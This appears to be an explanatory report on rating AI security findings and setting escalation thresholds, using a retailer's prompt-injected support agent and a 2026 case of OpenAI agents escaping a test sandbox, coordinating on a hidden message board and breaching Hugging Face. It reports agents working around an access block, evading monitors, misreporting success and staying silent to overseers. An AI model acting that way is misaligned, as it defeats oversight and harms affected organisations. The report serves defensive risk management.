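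Such disagreements are common. For *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2024), Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues surveyed 196 CVSS users and found that they scored certain metrics inconsistently, even for widespread types of flaw. In a follow-up with 59 participants, 68% rated the severity of the same flaws differently than before. The study covered CVSS 3.1, the previous version, but many of that version's metrics remain in 4.0.

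NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Patchstack as of 04/02/2026* (2026) compares NVD's assessments with those of the security company Patchstack. For one flaw, CVE-2023-27459, the two agreed on four of eight metrics. They agreed on how an attacker would exploit the flaw, but not on the consequences. This may be partly because NVD assumes the worst case when a report omits details.

Scope, which recorded whether an attack crossed a security boundary, was also disputed. It was the only point of disagreement over CVE-2023-4122 in NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Fluid Attacks as of 12/06/2025* (2025). CVSS 4.0 replaced scope with separate impact metrics for the vulnerable system and for other systems. That may help, but assessors still have to decide where one system ends and another begins, which isn't obvious when an agent is connected to a mailbox, a database and a supplier's model.

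Supporters of CVSS can fairly reply that FIRST requires anyone who publishes a score to include its vector string, a compact list of the chosen values, so readers can see exactly where two assessors differ. They can also reply that much of the criticism concerns base scores used alone. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* encourages organisations to add information about threats and their own defences. But even a complete CVSS score measures severity, and NVD states that CVSS is not a measure of risk, so the retailer can't enter 8.2 in the exposure field of its register.

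### OWASP's scoring system for AI agents

OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, has developed the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) to account for what an agent can do with a flaw. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, announced version 0.8 in March 2026. It starts with a CVSS 4.0 score and adds part of the distance between that score and 10:

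AIVSS = [CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier] × mitigation factor

The factor sum covers ten characteristics of the agent. OWASP assigns 0 to one that is absent, 0.5 to one that is limited and 1 to one that is fully present. The retailer's agent might score as follows:

| Factor | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 1 | It sends replies without approval. |
| Tools | 0.5 | It reads records and sends email, but cannot change records. |
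| Natural language | 1 | The text of an email determines what it looks up. |
| Context | 0.5 | It uses emails and order records. |
| Non-determinism | 1 | The same attack succeeds on some attempts and fails on others. |
| Opacity | 0.5 | Logs show its queries, but not why it made them. |
| Memory | 0.5 | It remembers the current email exchange only. |
| Changing identity | 0 | It always uses the same account. |
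| Other agents | 0 | It works alone. |
| Self-modification | 0 | It cannot change its own instructions or tools. |

The sum is 5. The threat multiplier is 1 for a flaw that attackers already exploit, 0.97 for one with a demonstrated attack and 0.5 for a theoretical one. The red team has demonstrated the attack, so the score is 8.2 + 1.8 × 0.5 × 0.97, which rounds to 9.1 and makes the finding critical. If the assessor had rated the loss of confidentiality as low, the score would have been 8.1, which is high severity.

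The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or missing safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong, validated ones. If the retailer's interim staff checks count as partial, the score falls to 7.5. Strong, validated safeguards would lower it to about 6.1, the minimum this factor allows. OWASP says it limits the reduction because agents are unpredictable, but describes 0.67 as provisional and based on consensus rather than data.

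AIVSS has no input for the success rate. OWASP argues that assessors of agents should consider probability rather than simple exploitability, but the only related input in its formula is a score for how much the agent's behaviour varies, and more variation raises the severity score. If the support agent fell for the attack every time, its CVSS score would rise to 8.7, but its non-determinism score might drop to 0. The AIVSS result would then be 9.2, a tenth of a point higher than when the attack works only occasionally.

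The method also pushes scores towards the top of the scale. CVSS rates three of OWASP's ten worked examples as critical, three as high, three as medium and one as low, while AIVSS rates seven as critical and three as high. These examples illustrate major types of risk, so scores for ordinary findings may vary more. But an organisation that rated most of its findings critical would have little basis for deciding which to fix first.

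OWASP's most striking example depends on a questionable setting. An attacker gradually changes an online assistant's goal through conversation, and the flaw scores 2.1 under CVSS but 7.1 under AIVSS. The CVSS score is low partly because OWASP marked the attack as requiring active user interaction, on the grounds that the attacker must hold a dialogue. But FIRST defines user interaction as participation by a human other than the attacker. Without the user interaction setting, the scores would be 6.3 under CVSS and 8.6 under AIVSS, and the gap would shrink from 5 points to 2.3.

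AIVSS is most useful for deciding where to look for a remedy. When the agent's characteristics account for most of a score, OWASP recommends restricting its tools, autonomy or memory instead of concentrating on the original flaw. That fits the support agent, whose access to every customer record causes most of the harm. OWASP also warns against averaging scores or ranking findings by decimal places within a band, which is sensible because the inputs depend so much on judgment.

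### Severity categories without a formula

Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) introduced categories for flaws in AI systems. Microsoft rates severity with a table of attack types and consequences instead of a calculation. Prompt injection is "critical" if it lets an attacker take another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user doing anything. If the user has to click something, it is "important", the next level down. If the attacker can only influence what the model writes, Microsoft treats the problem as a content issue and assesses it separately.

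The support-agent finding is critical by this standard, because the agent answers the email without any action by the customer whose data it discloses. The retailer isn't bound by Microsoft's table, but two assessors would probably agree more easily using it than using CVSS. Microsoft also considers ease of exploitation, but it doesn't state how many attempts would make an attack difficult enough to lower its level, so the 15% rate has no defined effect.

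Anthropic deals with unreliable attacks more explicitly in a July 2026 draft scale, which rates jailbreaks that help with hacking from 0 to 4. Jailbreaks are prompts that bypass a model's safeguards. Assessors add up scores for how much the jailbreak helps an attacker, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. They lower the score for help if an attacker needs expertise to pick out the few useful answers from many bad ones.

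Assessors may then raise the total but never lower it. For example, they may raise it when a jailbreak seldom works but a single output is dangerous enough to need a response, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software. This rule would suit the retailer's finding, though the scale would not. An attack that exposed the entire customer database on one try in a thousand would still need urgent attention, because the attacker needs to succeed only once.

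### Which score should go in the register?

The same 40 emails have now produced quite different ratings:

| Method | Rating before interim checks | Effect of the 15% success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood-and-impact matrix | 16 of 25 | Contributes to the likelihood score |
| CVSS 4.0, base metrics | 8.2, high (or 6.3, medium) | Lowers the score by 0.5 (or 0.6) |
| AIVSS 0.8 | 9.1, critical (or 8.1, high) | No direct effect |
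| Microsoft's categories | Critical | At the assessor's discretion |

CVSS and AIVSS give different severity bands even for the same facts, because AIVSS adds points for the agent's autonomy and other characteristics. Microsoft's category is higher than the CVSS band because Microsoft rates a prompt injection as critical if it takes another person's data without their involvement. An average of these ratings would have no useful meaning.

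The retailer would do better to use one severity scale for every AI finding and record the success rate separately, with the number of attempts. It should also keep the likelihood score, because that is the only one of these ratings that changes substantially with the number of attackers. If it chooses CVSS or AIVSS, the entry should include the version and the individual values. Otherwise, someone who sees the score rise from 8.2 to 9.1 may think the agent has become more dangerous when the assessor has only changed methods.

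### The loss exceedance curve

An organisation can also estimate losses in money instead of using bands. A loss exceedance curve shows, for each amount, the chance of losing more than that in a given period, usually a year. Analysts can draw one with Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer generates thousands of possible years from ranges of plausible inputs. NIST's guide to risk analysis, *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* (Quinn, Ivy and colleagues, 2025), covers Monte Carlo simulation, three-point estimates, which use a low, a high and a most likely value, and Bayesian analysis, which updates an estimate as evidence arrives.

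For each simulated year of the support agent, the computer would draw the number of attackers and emails, use the success rate to decide whether a disclosure happens, and, if one does, draw its cost. After 10,000 simulated years, the share of years with losses above £100,000 gives one point on the curve.

A simplified version needs no simulation. Suppose one attacker a year sends ten emails, and the retailer withdraws the agent after any disclosure, so there is at most one disclosure a year. The loss figures below are invented.

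| Loss greater than | Chance if a disclosure happens | Chance in any year |
|---|---|---|
| £0 | 100% | 80% |
| £100,000 | 50% | 40% |
| £500,000 | 10% | 8% |
| £2 million | 1% | 0.8% |

If the retailer's leadership will accept no more than a 5% annual chance of losing over £500,000, the agent exceeds that limit, even allowing for the uncertainty in the red-team result. The annual chance would be about 5.2% with a success rate of 7% per email, and about 9.7% with a rate of 29%. But if an attacker appeared only every other year, the chance would be 4%, within the limit. The decision therefore depends more on how often people attack than on the exact success rate, so another few hundred test emails would not settle it.

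Restricting the agent to the sender's own order would also change the curve, because a large loss would be much less likely even if the injection still worked. A matrix could show this change only if the impact moved to a lower band.

The curve needs data that many organisations don't have. The retailer's red team can supply the success rate, and its own records may help estimate the cost of customer complaints and fraud, but a young system has little history of large losses. Published incidents are a limited substitute. *CORTEX* (2025), a proposed method for scoring AI risks, draws on more than 1,200 cases from the AI Incident Database, but reported incidents exclude attacks that failed or went unnoticed, and they can't show how many people will try to trick one retailer's support agent in a year.

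The smooth curve and the matrix both rely on guesses about the same things. The curve may make those guesses look like measurements, while the matrix hides them inside its bands. The retailer can reduce the guesswork by logging suspected injections in the support inbox, including failed ones. After several months it would have its own estimate of how often attackers try, though the count would miss any attack that looked like an ordinary email.

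## How are escalation thresholds set?

The retailer's leaders set limits in advance to determine whether the support agent's severity ratings should go to the head of customer service, the security chief or the board, because the ratings alone don't establish who should act.

### From risk appetite to a measurable limit

Leaders usually start with a risk appetite, a broad statement of the kinds and amount of risk they will accept in pursuit of the organisation's aims. Managers then turn it into a measurable risk tolerance. Quinn and colleagues give the example of a global retailer whose leaders want as little disruption as possible to its customer-facing websites. Under the matching tolerance, regional managers may permit outages of up to four hours for no more than 5% of customers. That limit also works as an escalation threshold, because regional managers have no authority to accept an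 outage that lasts longer or affects more customers.

Another of their examples combines a number with a strict condition. A university accepts the loss or theft of up to 10% of students' laptops, but only if it bans sensitive information from them. An organisation could set a similar limit for an AI agent, accepting a certain share of clumsy replies only while the agent has no access to customer records.

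A tolerance can also be too narrow. In a third example, a government agency must patch critical flaws with a severity score of 10 within 14 days. Read literally, the rule sets no deadline for a flaw that scores 9.9, even though two competent assessors can easily differ by more than a tenth of a point.

If a risk exceeds its tolerance and no affordable safeguard or insurance can bring it back within that tolerance, Quinn and colleagues expect the system's owner to go to more senior managers. Together they may tighten the system's security requirements, redesign or drop the system, or reconsider the tolerance. Reconsidering it is legitimate, but an organisation that raises its tolerance every time a risk exceeds it has no real limit. The people who set the original tolerance should approve any change and record their reasons.

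Waiting until a risk exceeds its tolerance leaves little time to respond, so organisations also watch key risk indicators for early signs of trouble. The warning threshold should be low enough to leave time for a repair. If a repair usually takes a month, for example, a warning one week ahead is too late.

Campos and colleagues argue that regulators should set the tolerance for risks to the public, as they do in aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. In early 2025, Campos and colleagues wrote that no AI developer had explicitly set a comparable limit. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, severe harms include a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, but the framework doesn't set a maximum annual probability for such an incident.

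### Matching risk indicators with controls

Campos and colleagues pair each threshold on a key risk indicator with a threshold on a key control indicator that the safeguards must meet. Choosing any two of the risk threshold, the control threshold and the risk tolerance determines the third.

Campos and colleagues recommend control indicators for both theft and misuse of a model. In their fictional Cybench example, a developer whose model gets a high enough hacking score must maintain security level 3, which describes protection against theft. A model protected from theft could still help a customer break into a network, so the developer would also need an indicator for misuse, such as the number of conversations each month in which users bypass its safeguards.

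The retailer can work out its own pairing from the figures in its loss estimate. Its leaders accept at most a 5% annual chance of losing more than £500,000, and a disclosure has a 10% chance of costing that much. The annual chance of a disclosure must therefore stay at or below 50%. If attackers send k emails a year and each succeeds with probability p, this means:

1 − (1 − p)^k ≤ 0.5, or p ≤ 1 − 0.5^(1/k)

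The number of attack emails is the risk indicator, and the success rate after safeguards is the control indicator.

| Attack emails a year | Highest acceptable success rate | Clean test emails needed to show this with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.7% | about 45 |
| 50 | 1.4% | about 220 |
| 200 | 0.35% | about 870 |

The agent's measured rate of 15% is too high even for 10 emails a year. If an email filter lowered the rate to 5%, the agent would be acceptable at 10 emails a year but not at 50. The retailer could set a warning threshold at 35 suspicious emails in the past twelve months, which might give it time to run the larger test before the count reached 50.

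Campos and colleagues recommend that a developer pause development if it can't reach the required level of control. For the retailer, the equivalent is to keep staff checking every reply that contains customer data or take the agent offline. Campos and colleagues also recommend setting the thresholds before a model's final training run, when there is less commercial pressure to weaken them. Developers can often predict from smaller models which thresholds the new one will cross, and strong security takes a long time to build.

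### The severity ladder

Indicators track a risk over weeks or months. For individual cases, organisations use a severity ladder, which assigns each level a condition, a list of people to inform, a deadline and someone with authority to stop the system. Level 1 is often at or near the top, as with the "Sev 1" rating that Meta gave an incident involving an AI agent. The retailer's ladder, which is invented, might look like this:

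| Level | Condition | Who hears about it | Deadline | Who may stop the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent is disclosing many customers' records or acting outside its permissions. | Chief executive, security chief, Helen Marsh, lawyers | 15 minutes | Any responder or support supervisor on duty |
| 2 | The agent has disclosed a real customer's record, or responders cannot rule this out. | Security chief, Helen Marsh | 1 hour | Any responder or support supervisor on duty |
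| 3 | A test shows that an outsider could obtain customer data, or seven suspicious emails arrive in a week. | Helen Marsh, security team | Same working day | Helen Marsh or the head of the security team |
| 4 | A filter blocks one suspicious email, or a test finds a weakness that exposes no customer data. | The agent's engineer | Weekly summary | Helen Marsh, on the engineer's advice |

Fairly junior staff can stop the agent at the two most serious levels, because waiting for a manager could do more harm than an unnecessary hour of slower customer service. The retailer could require Helen Marsh's approval to restart it after a level 3 case, and the security chief's after anything worse. It should also count the escalation deadline from the first alert instead of from when someone confirms the problem, or a slow investigation could postpone the escalation indefinitely.

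The authority to stop a system is useful only if the mechanism works. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that in September 2026 an OpenAI agent reached the internet from a training sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it, and ran for two and a half hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) dates the escape to 20 September and adds that the kill switch failed. In November, OpenAI introduced a central system for stopping research models, described in *Control Room*. The system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also if the system itself fails. The 35 seconds don't include the time it takes to notice a problem and decide to act, which a severity ladder is meant to shorten.

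Software can also start an escalation. In long-running agent sessions at OpenAI, a monitor can pause the work and ask the user to review it, and the user can resume it if the alarm was false. This works well for minor alarms. For a serious one, somebody else should probably decide whether to resume, because the user wants the task finished and may not know what else the agent could damage.

### What should trigger escalation?

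The simplest trigger is harm that has already happened. It causes few false alarms, because people can usually agree on whether, for example, an agent disclosed a customer's record. But it comes too late to prevent the first loss, and it doesn't catch near misses. Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* that one agent at OpenAI met an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around it. The agent split its work into smaller steps so that no single step looked suspicious, before switching to a permitted approach. A trigger based only on harm might well not have caught this case, yet OpenAI's review led it to change instructions that had encouraged the behaviour.

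Triggers based on potential harm catch such cases. Their weakness is that people can imagine a scenario in which almost any flaw leads to disaster. An organisation can limit this by judging potential harm by what the agent could do with its current permissions. A successful injection would then go to level 3 if the agent can read every customer's record, but stay at level 4 if it can read only published delivery prices.

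Repeated small findings may reveal a problem that no single case does. Quinn and colleagues warn that minor audit findings can spread across systems and together become a serious risk. It is hard to decide how many findings should trigger escalation. Suppose the retailer normally receives two suspicious emails a week, arriving at random. A threshold of five emails a week would cause a false alarm about once every 19 weeks, while a threshold of seven would cause one about once every four years. But if a real campaign raised the average to six a week, the threshold of five would be reached in the first week 71% of the time, and the threshold of seven only 39% of the time. The retailer's choice of seven therefore saves staff time but makes a late response more likely.

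Uncertainty about scope is a reason to escalate even when the known harm is small. If an agent has disclosed one record and its query log is missing, responders can't tell whether it disclosed a thousand more. The case should stay at the higher level until they can rule that out. OpenAI has applied similar caution to capability thresholds, treating models as having crossed one when it could not rule this out. The drawback is that a team with poor logs will escalate constantly, although this may help it get funding for better ones.

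These triggers work best together. The retailer's level 2 combines actual harm with uncertainty, and level 3 combines potential harm with repetition. A legal duty to report a case to a regulator can apply at any of the retailer's internal levels, so the level doesn't determine whether the retailer must report.

### When is a review worth its cost?

Suppose a review by senior staff costs $2,000 and could prevent an incident that would cost $500,000. If p is the probability of the incident, L the loss and C the cost of the review, escalation is worthwhile when:

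p × L > C, or p > C ÷ L

Here C ÷ L is 2,000 ÷ 500,000, or 0.4%, so the company should escalate any case with a higher probability of being a real incident. At exactly 0.4%, it would conduct an average of 250 reviews for each real incident, spending $500,000 to avoid a $500,000 loss.

This threshold is much lower than most people would choose by instinct. An engineer who is 98% sure that an alert is harmless may see no reason to bother a manager, but the remaining 2% chance of harm is five times the threshold. Nobody can estimate such probabilities to a tenth of a percentage point, so the calculation is most useful for showing staff that they should escalate many cases that will turn out to be harmless.

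The formula assumes that a review prevents the entire loss. If it prevents only half, the threshold doubles to 0.8%. A review that takes a week while the agent keeps running may prevent very little of the loss, so the threshold should be lower when reviews are fast. If the company takes the agent offline during the review and loses $8,000 in business, C rises to $10,000 and the threshold to 2%. The company might do better to limit the agent's permissions than to shut it down.

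Average cost is a poor guide for incidents that could kill people or bankrupt the company. For these incidents, the company's risk tolerance should take precedence, even if skipping the review would cost less on average.

### Alert fatigue and related cases

The formula also leaves out the effect that each review has on the others. People who see hundreds of false alarms tend to check the next alert less carefully, a problem known as alert fatigue. Suppose a team receives 200 alerts a month, of which 20 are real problems, and recognises 90% of the real ones, or 18. It then lowers its threshold and receives another 1,000 alerts, of which five are real. Each new alert has a 0.5% chance of being real, so under the formula, all of them should be reviewed. But if the extra work reduces the team's recognition rate to 60%, it will find only 15 of the 25 real problems, fewer than before. These numbers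 are invented, but any organisation can measure the effect by mixing known test cases into its alerts and counting how many its reviewers catch.

A cheaper first review by software can reduce the number of cases people need to examine. If software can check a case for $2, then by the formula it is worth checking any case with a probability above 0.0004%, and people can concentrate on the cases the software passes on. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers followed by a human response. The first layer uses activation probes, which are small detectors that read signals inside the model, and the later ones use AI reviewers and investigators. However, each layer can also discard a real problem. If four layers each pass on 95% of the real cases and make their mistakes independently, people will see only about 81% of them.

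Related cases can change the calculation in the opposite direction. Suppose ten teams use the same AI model, and each reports an odd result that has a 0.1% chance of leading to a $500,000 loss. None of the reports reaches the 0.4% threshold on its own. If their causes are unrelated, ten reviews would cost $20,000 and prevent an average loss of only $5,000. But if a single fault in the model caused all ten, one $2,000 review could cover them all. The chance of a serious fault would still be 0.1%, but the loss would be $5 million, so the review would be worthwhile because it would prevent an average loss of $5,000. Someone therefore has to look for common causes before applying the threshold to individual reports.

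### OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI published figures that give some idea of how many alerts a large developer has to handle. Over five months of monitoring coding agents used by its own staff, it had reviewed tens of millions of trajectories, which are records of everything an agent did in a session. Tarre reported that the monitor used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking model to read each conversation, including the agent's reasoning and tool use. The monitor assigned a severity level within 30 minutes of the session's end and sent suspicious cases to people.

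No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious behaviour such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 conversations led to moderate-severity alerts, which went to the Safety Oversight team and the Security Incident Response and Investigation team. Many came from red-team tests, but Tarre doesn't give the exact share or the number of less serious alerts.

A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day, which two teams could plausibly investigate with care. If the total was 20 million trajectories, only one in 20,000 produced a moderate alert. By contrast, *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe monitor evasion in around 2% and severe misrepresentation of success in a similar share. Examples included agents that merged code without authorisation or falsely claimed approval from a reviewing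 agent. At that rate, 20 million sessions would produce about 400,000 severe cases of each behaviour. The gap shows how much the number of alerts can depend on where an organisation sets its severity thresholds. It doesn't prove that OpenAI missed anything, because the two groups studied different agents and users and presumably defined severity differently.

The absence of top-level alerts is encouraging but limited evidence. The monitor flagged every case that employees had reported separately, and it also found unreported cases. But employee reports are a fairly easy test because they include only behaviour that somebody noticed. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure how often the monitor missed problems in ordinary use. Less than 0.1% of traffic was outside the monitor's coverage, mostly in bespoke or local setups. However, 0.1% of 20 million would be 20,000 trajectories,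 and an agent may be most likely to find a gap in the safeguards in unusual setups.

Timing also limits what escalation could achieve, because this version of the monitor reviewed sessions after they ended. An agent could finish a harmful action before anyone received an alert, so even a 15-minute deadline for informing managers would start too late to prevent it.

### OpenAI's incident response plan

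OpenAI also has an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, summarised in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. A case may begin with automated monitoring, an employee's report, user feedback, a message from a regulator or journalist, or a review of activity on or off OpenAI's platform. Staff then decide whether the event is an AI safety incident, determine its severity and notify the appropriate internal teams.

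Response teams establish the cause, scope and impact, and contain the incident if necessary. After the investigation, OpenAI works on longer-term repairs and may hold a retrospective to record what it learned. It separately considers whether it has to report the incident to the authorities.

The published summary doesn't define the severity levels or name the teams that hear about each one. It also doesn't set internal deadlines or identify who may stop a model and who may restart it. OpenAI has a separate plan for cybersecurity incidents, and the summary doesn't specify which plan takes priority when an AI agent breaks into a computer system, an event that could fall under both.

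The full plan may well specify all of this, and OpenAI has a reasonable argument for keeping some of it private. Attackers or a capable AI agent could try to stay below the alert thresholds if they knew exactly what they were. That argument is much weaker for deadlines and for the job title of the person who can stop a model. Without a published deadline, outsiders cannot tell whether the two and a half hours it took to stop the agent in September exceeded OpenAI's limit.

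## Why can early warnings fail to reach the people who decide?

OpenAI published the summary of its incident response plan in May 2026. Late that month, one of its teams noticed AI agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission, but testing continued. About six weeks later, OpenAI's agents got out of the test environment during a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test to measure the agents' full abilities. It has since published enough detail to trace most of the warnings that came before the breach.

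### Who knew what, and when

The table draws on OpenAI's technical report of 26 August 2026 and its blog post of the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*.

| Date (2026) | Event | Who knew at OpenAI | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents leave each other messages on a shared internal service and reach the internet. | One internal team | No known escalation |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags suspicious activity. Responders trace it to agents in a cybersecurity test, who are using the service as a message board. | On-call responders | Let the test continue |
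| 4–5 July | Heavy use by the agents causes an outage. Responders find that someone has taken control of the service. | Incident responders and their leaders | Open a security incident, revoke credentials and rebuild the service |
| 7 July | The repairs are in place. | The same group, presumably | Restart cybersecurity tests |
| 8–13 July | Agents get out again, set up a new message board and break into Hugging Face. | Nobody | None |
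| 16–17 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach. | Staff who read the announcement | Ask Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flags unusual activity inside OpenAI. | Incident responders | Stop the tests |
| 20 July | Responders find Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. | Responders, then executives | Inform Hugging Face and begin containment |
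| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role. | The public | |

During the breach, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reported that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Any of these agents could in principle have raised the alarm. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), investigators found only a handful that considered telling OpenAI, and none of them did so.

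OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first public statement that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. That is accurate for the 19 July alert, which concerned OpenAI's own systems. But by then Hugging Face had already detected, contained and announced the attack, and OpenAI connected the two cases only when it compared credentials with Hugging Face on 20 July.

Even on 19 July, responders moved more slowly than the agents. The alert came at 12:03 UTC. At 14:43, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, from OpenAI's cloud systems. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert.

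### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI says the message board's existence and the significance of the agents' communication were "not apparent" to the leaders who handled the July incident. The company acknowledges that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the breach. Its technical report says some early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response, while the blog post says they "should" have.

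On 27 June, eight days before OpenAI opened the security incident, the on-call responders also identified the message board. Counting the late-May team, at least two groups had now seen the behaviour, but neither observation gave the leaders a clear picture of it. OpenAI has not explained whether the late-May team told anyone else, or what the responders recorded after deciding that the test could continue.

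One likely reason is that each group saw something that looked fairly ordinary in its own field. The test asked models to exploit software flaws, so a responder who traced suspicious network activity to it had an innocent explanation. A research team might have seen agents leaving notes for each other as a curious training result. OpenAI now says that such behaviour doesn't always fit traditional categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can take several specialist teams.

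The outage was a more familiar problem for the leaders. Responders had a rebuilt service online about five and a half hours after opening the incident, which is quick if the problem is a compromised server. They removed exposed credentials and blocked the known route to administrator access. The rebuild cleared the message board as a side effect, although OpenAI had preserved the old storage. These fixes did not change the agents' tendency to look for ways to communicate and get online, and the agents reached the internet again within about a day of the restart.

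### Warnings that did reach executives

Some warnings reached senior people and still had little effect. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a republished New York Times article, describes emails that two employees sent to top executives months before the breach. The employees worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures in response.

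Their concern was justified. OpenAI monitored the reasoning of many of its models and coding agents, but not during the tests that led to the breach. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after learning what to look for.

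Five people told Reuters that OpenAI staff had raised security concerns with the company's leaders and board since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). One concern was that anyone with access to the company's code could see details of many unrelated projects. Some employees concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors than about security. OpenAI told Reuters that it invests heavily in security and keeps its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls.

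These accounts rely largely on anonymous sources, although the Times saw the emails. They describe a different failure from the one in OpenAI's technical report. The late-May team had a specific observation that apparently never reached the right leaders, while the two employees reached top executives with a general warning that had to be weighed against a release date. Better routing of reports could help with the first failure but not the second. For a general warning that has already reached executives, a company needs a rule that makes someone either fix the problem or formally accept the risk.

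### What might have changed the outcome?

OpenAI has not published its internal records of these decisions, so any answer is an inference from the timeline.

A shared risk register could have recorded in late May that agents in supposedly separate tests were communicating and reaching the internet, and named an owner for the risk. The responders on 27 June could then have seen that the behaviour was at least a month old and had occurred outside the test they were dealing with. That would have been a good reason to escalate, because it would have suggested that the problem lay in the models or the shared infrastructure. After the breach, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

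The responders already knew about the message board on 27 June and still let the test run. More information might not have changed their minds without an escalation threshold that covered the message board. A rule requiring them to report any unauthorised communication between isolated agents to a senior safety lead would have left less to their judgement. A risk register helps only if people can search it quickly under pressure and the research and security teams share it.

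Linking the related cases would probably have helped most on 5 July. Taken alone, the outage looked like a compromised service, and rebuilding that service was a sensible repair. Anyone who also knew of the cases from late May and 27 June would have had to consider whether the agents would do the same thing again. Blocking one route to administrator access would not stop agents from leaving each other messages or looking for another way out.

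The link might also have shortened the last stage. On 26 May, agents working on a research task used other people's Hugging Face accounts without permission. OpenAI has found no connection between this and the July breach, and may not have known about it at the time. But if a linked record had mentioned Hugging Face, its staff who contacted the company on 17 July might have suspected their own agents three days before they found the evidence.

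If restarting the tests had required approval, somebody would have had to check first, but that might have done very little by itself. One of the leaders who didn't know about the message board would have seen a repaired service, revoked credentials and a delayed test programme, and could reasonably have approved the restart. An executive who wanted the tests finished quickly might have approved it even with fuller information.

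The approval would have been more useful if the approver had made it conditional on a list of all related cases, evidence that the agents could no longer communicate, and live monitoring of the restarted tests. Monitoring seems the most valuable condition, because nobody at OpenAI knew on 7 July which route the agents would find next. If OpenAI's estimate is roughly right, monitored tests would have produced an alert before the breach. Someone would still have had to act on it, which the responders on 27 June did not do.

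### How OpenAI responded

OpenAI stopped work in stages. By 20 July it had blocked the cybersecurity test and cut most of the research environment's internet access. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work with the family of research models behind the attack and locked their weights, the numerical values that determine how a model behaves. It stopped training and running the main model and its derivatives on 25 July.

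On 29 July, OpenAI found and shut down another saved version it had missed from the same family. A company can quarantine only the copies it knows about, so an order to withdraw a model depends on an accurate inventory. OpenAI moved the versions it had found to restricted storage and began changing their encryption keys.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. In late August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and it had delayed its Astra model. It also moved staff to security and safety work. AsiaOne cites a source who said a senior executive, Thibault Sottiaux, reassigned a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security in August.

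Several new requirements address the missed warnings directly:

- OpenAI must monitor the reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations.
- The most severe alerts page security and research staff at any hour. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.
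- A new protocol will define which behaviours require escalation, including unauthorised coordination between agents, and which teams must respond.
- The protocol will also settle who may pause or end an activity, isolate systems and approve a restart.

The 30-minute rule might well have limited the damage on 19 July. If the first alert had paged staff immediately, they would have had to pause the tests by about 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the stored secrets. The rule might have made no difference on 27 June, because the responders had found the cause and might have called the alert a false positive on the grounds that it came from an authorised test. In such cases, the definition of behaviour that requires escalation matters more than the deadline, and OpenAI was still developing that definition in August.

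OpenAI is adding the protocol to its existing AI Safety Incident Response Plan. It also says it is strengthening how it carries out the plan, which suggests that the problem was partly how people used the plan, not only its wording.

### The board committee and outside advisers

The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversaw the review, and management briefed it regularly on the emergency restrictions and their effects. OpenAI also said it would take the completed review to the committee and to its Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders who assess safeguards and make recommendations to management. In its published accounts, OpenAI describes only oversight that took place after the breach and doesn't mention either group considering the restart on 7 July.

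A board committee could reasonably have required beforehand that a named executive approve test restarts after a security incident, and asked for a regular list of cases in which agents had crossed a boundary. The committee should not approve every restart itself, since that is management's job.

The security company CrowdStrike checked OpenAI's key findings and helped identify changes to its technology, policies and procedures. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, investigated the agents. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Redwood Research's report of the same title (2026) covers 26 June to 13 July.

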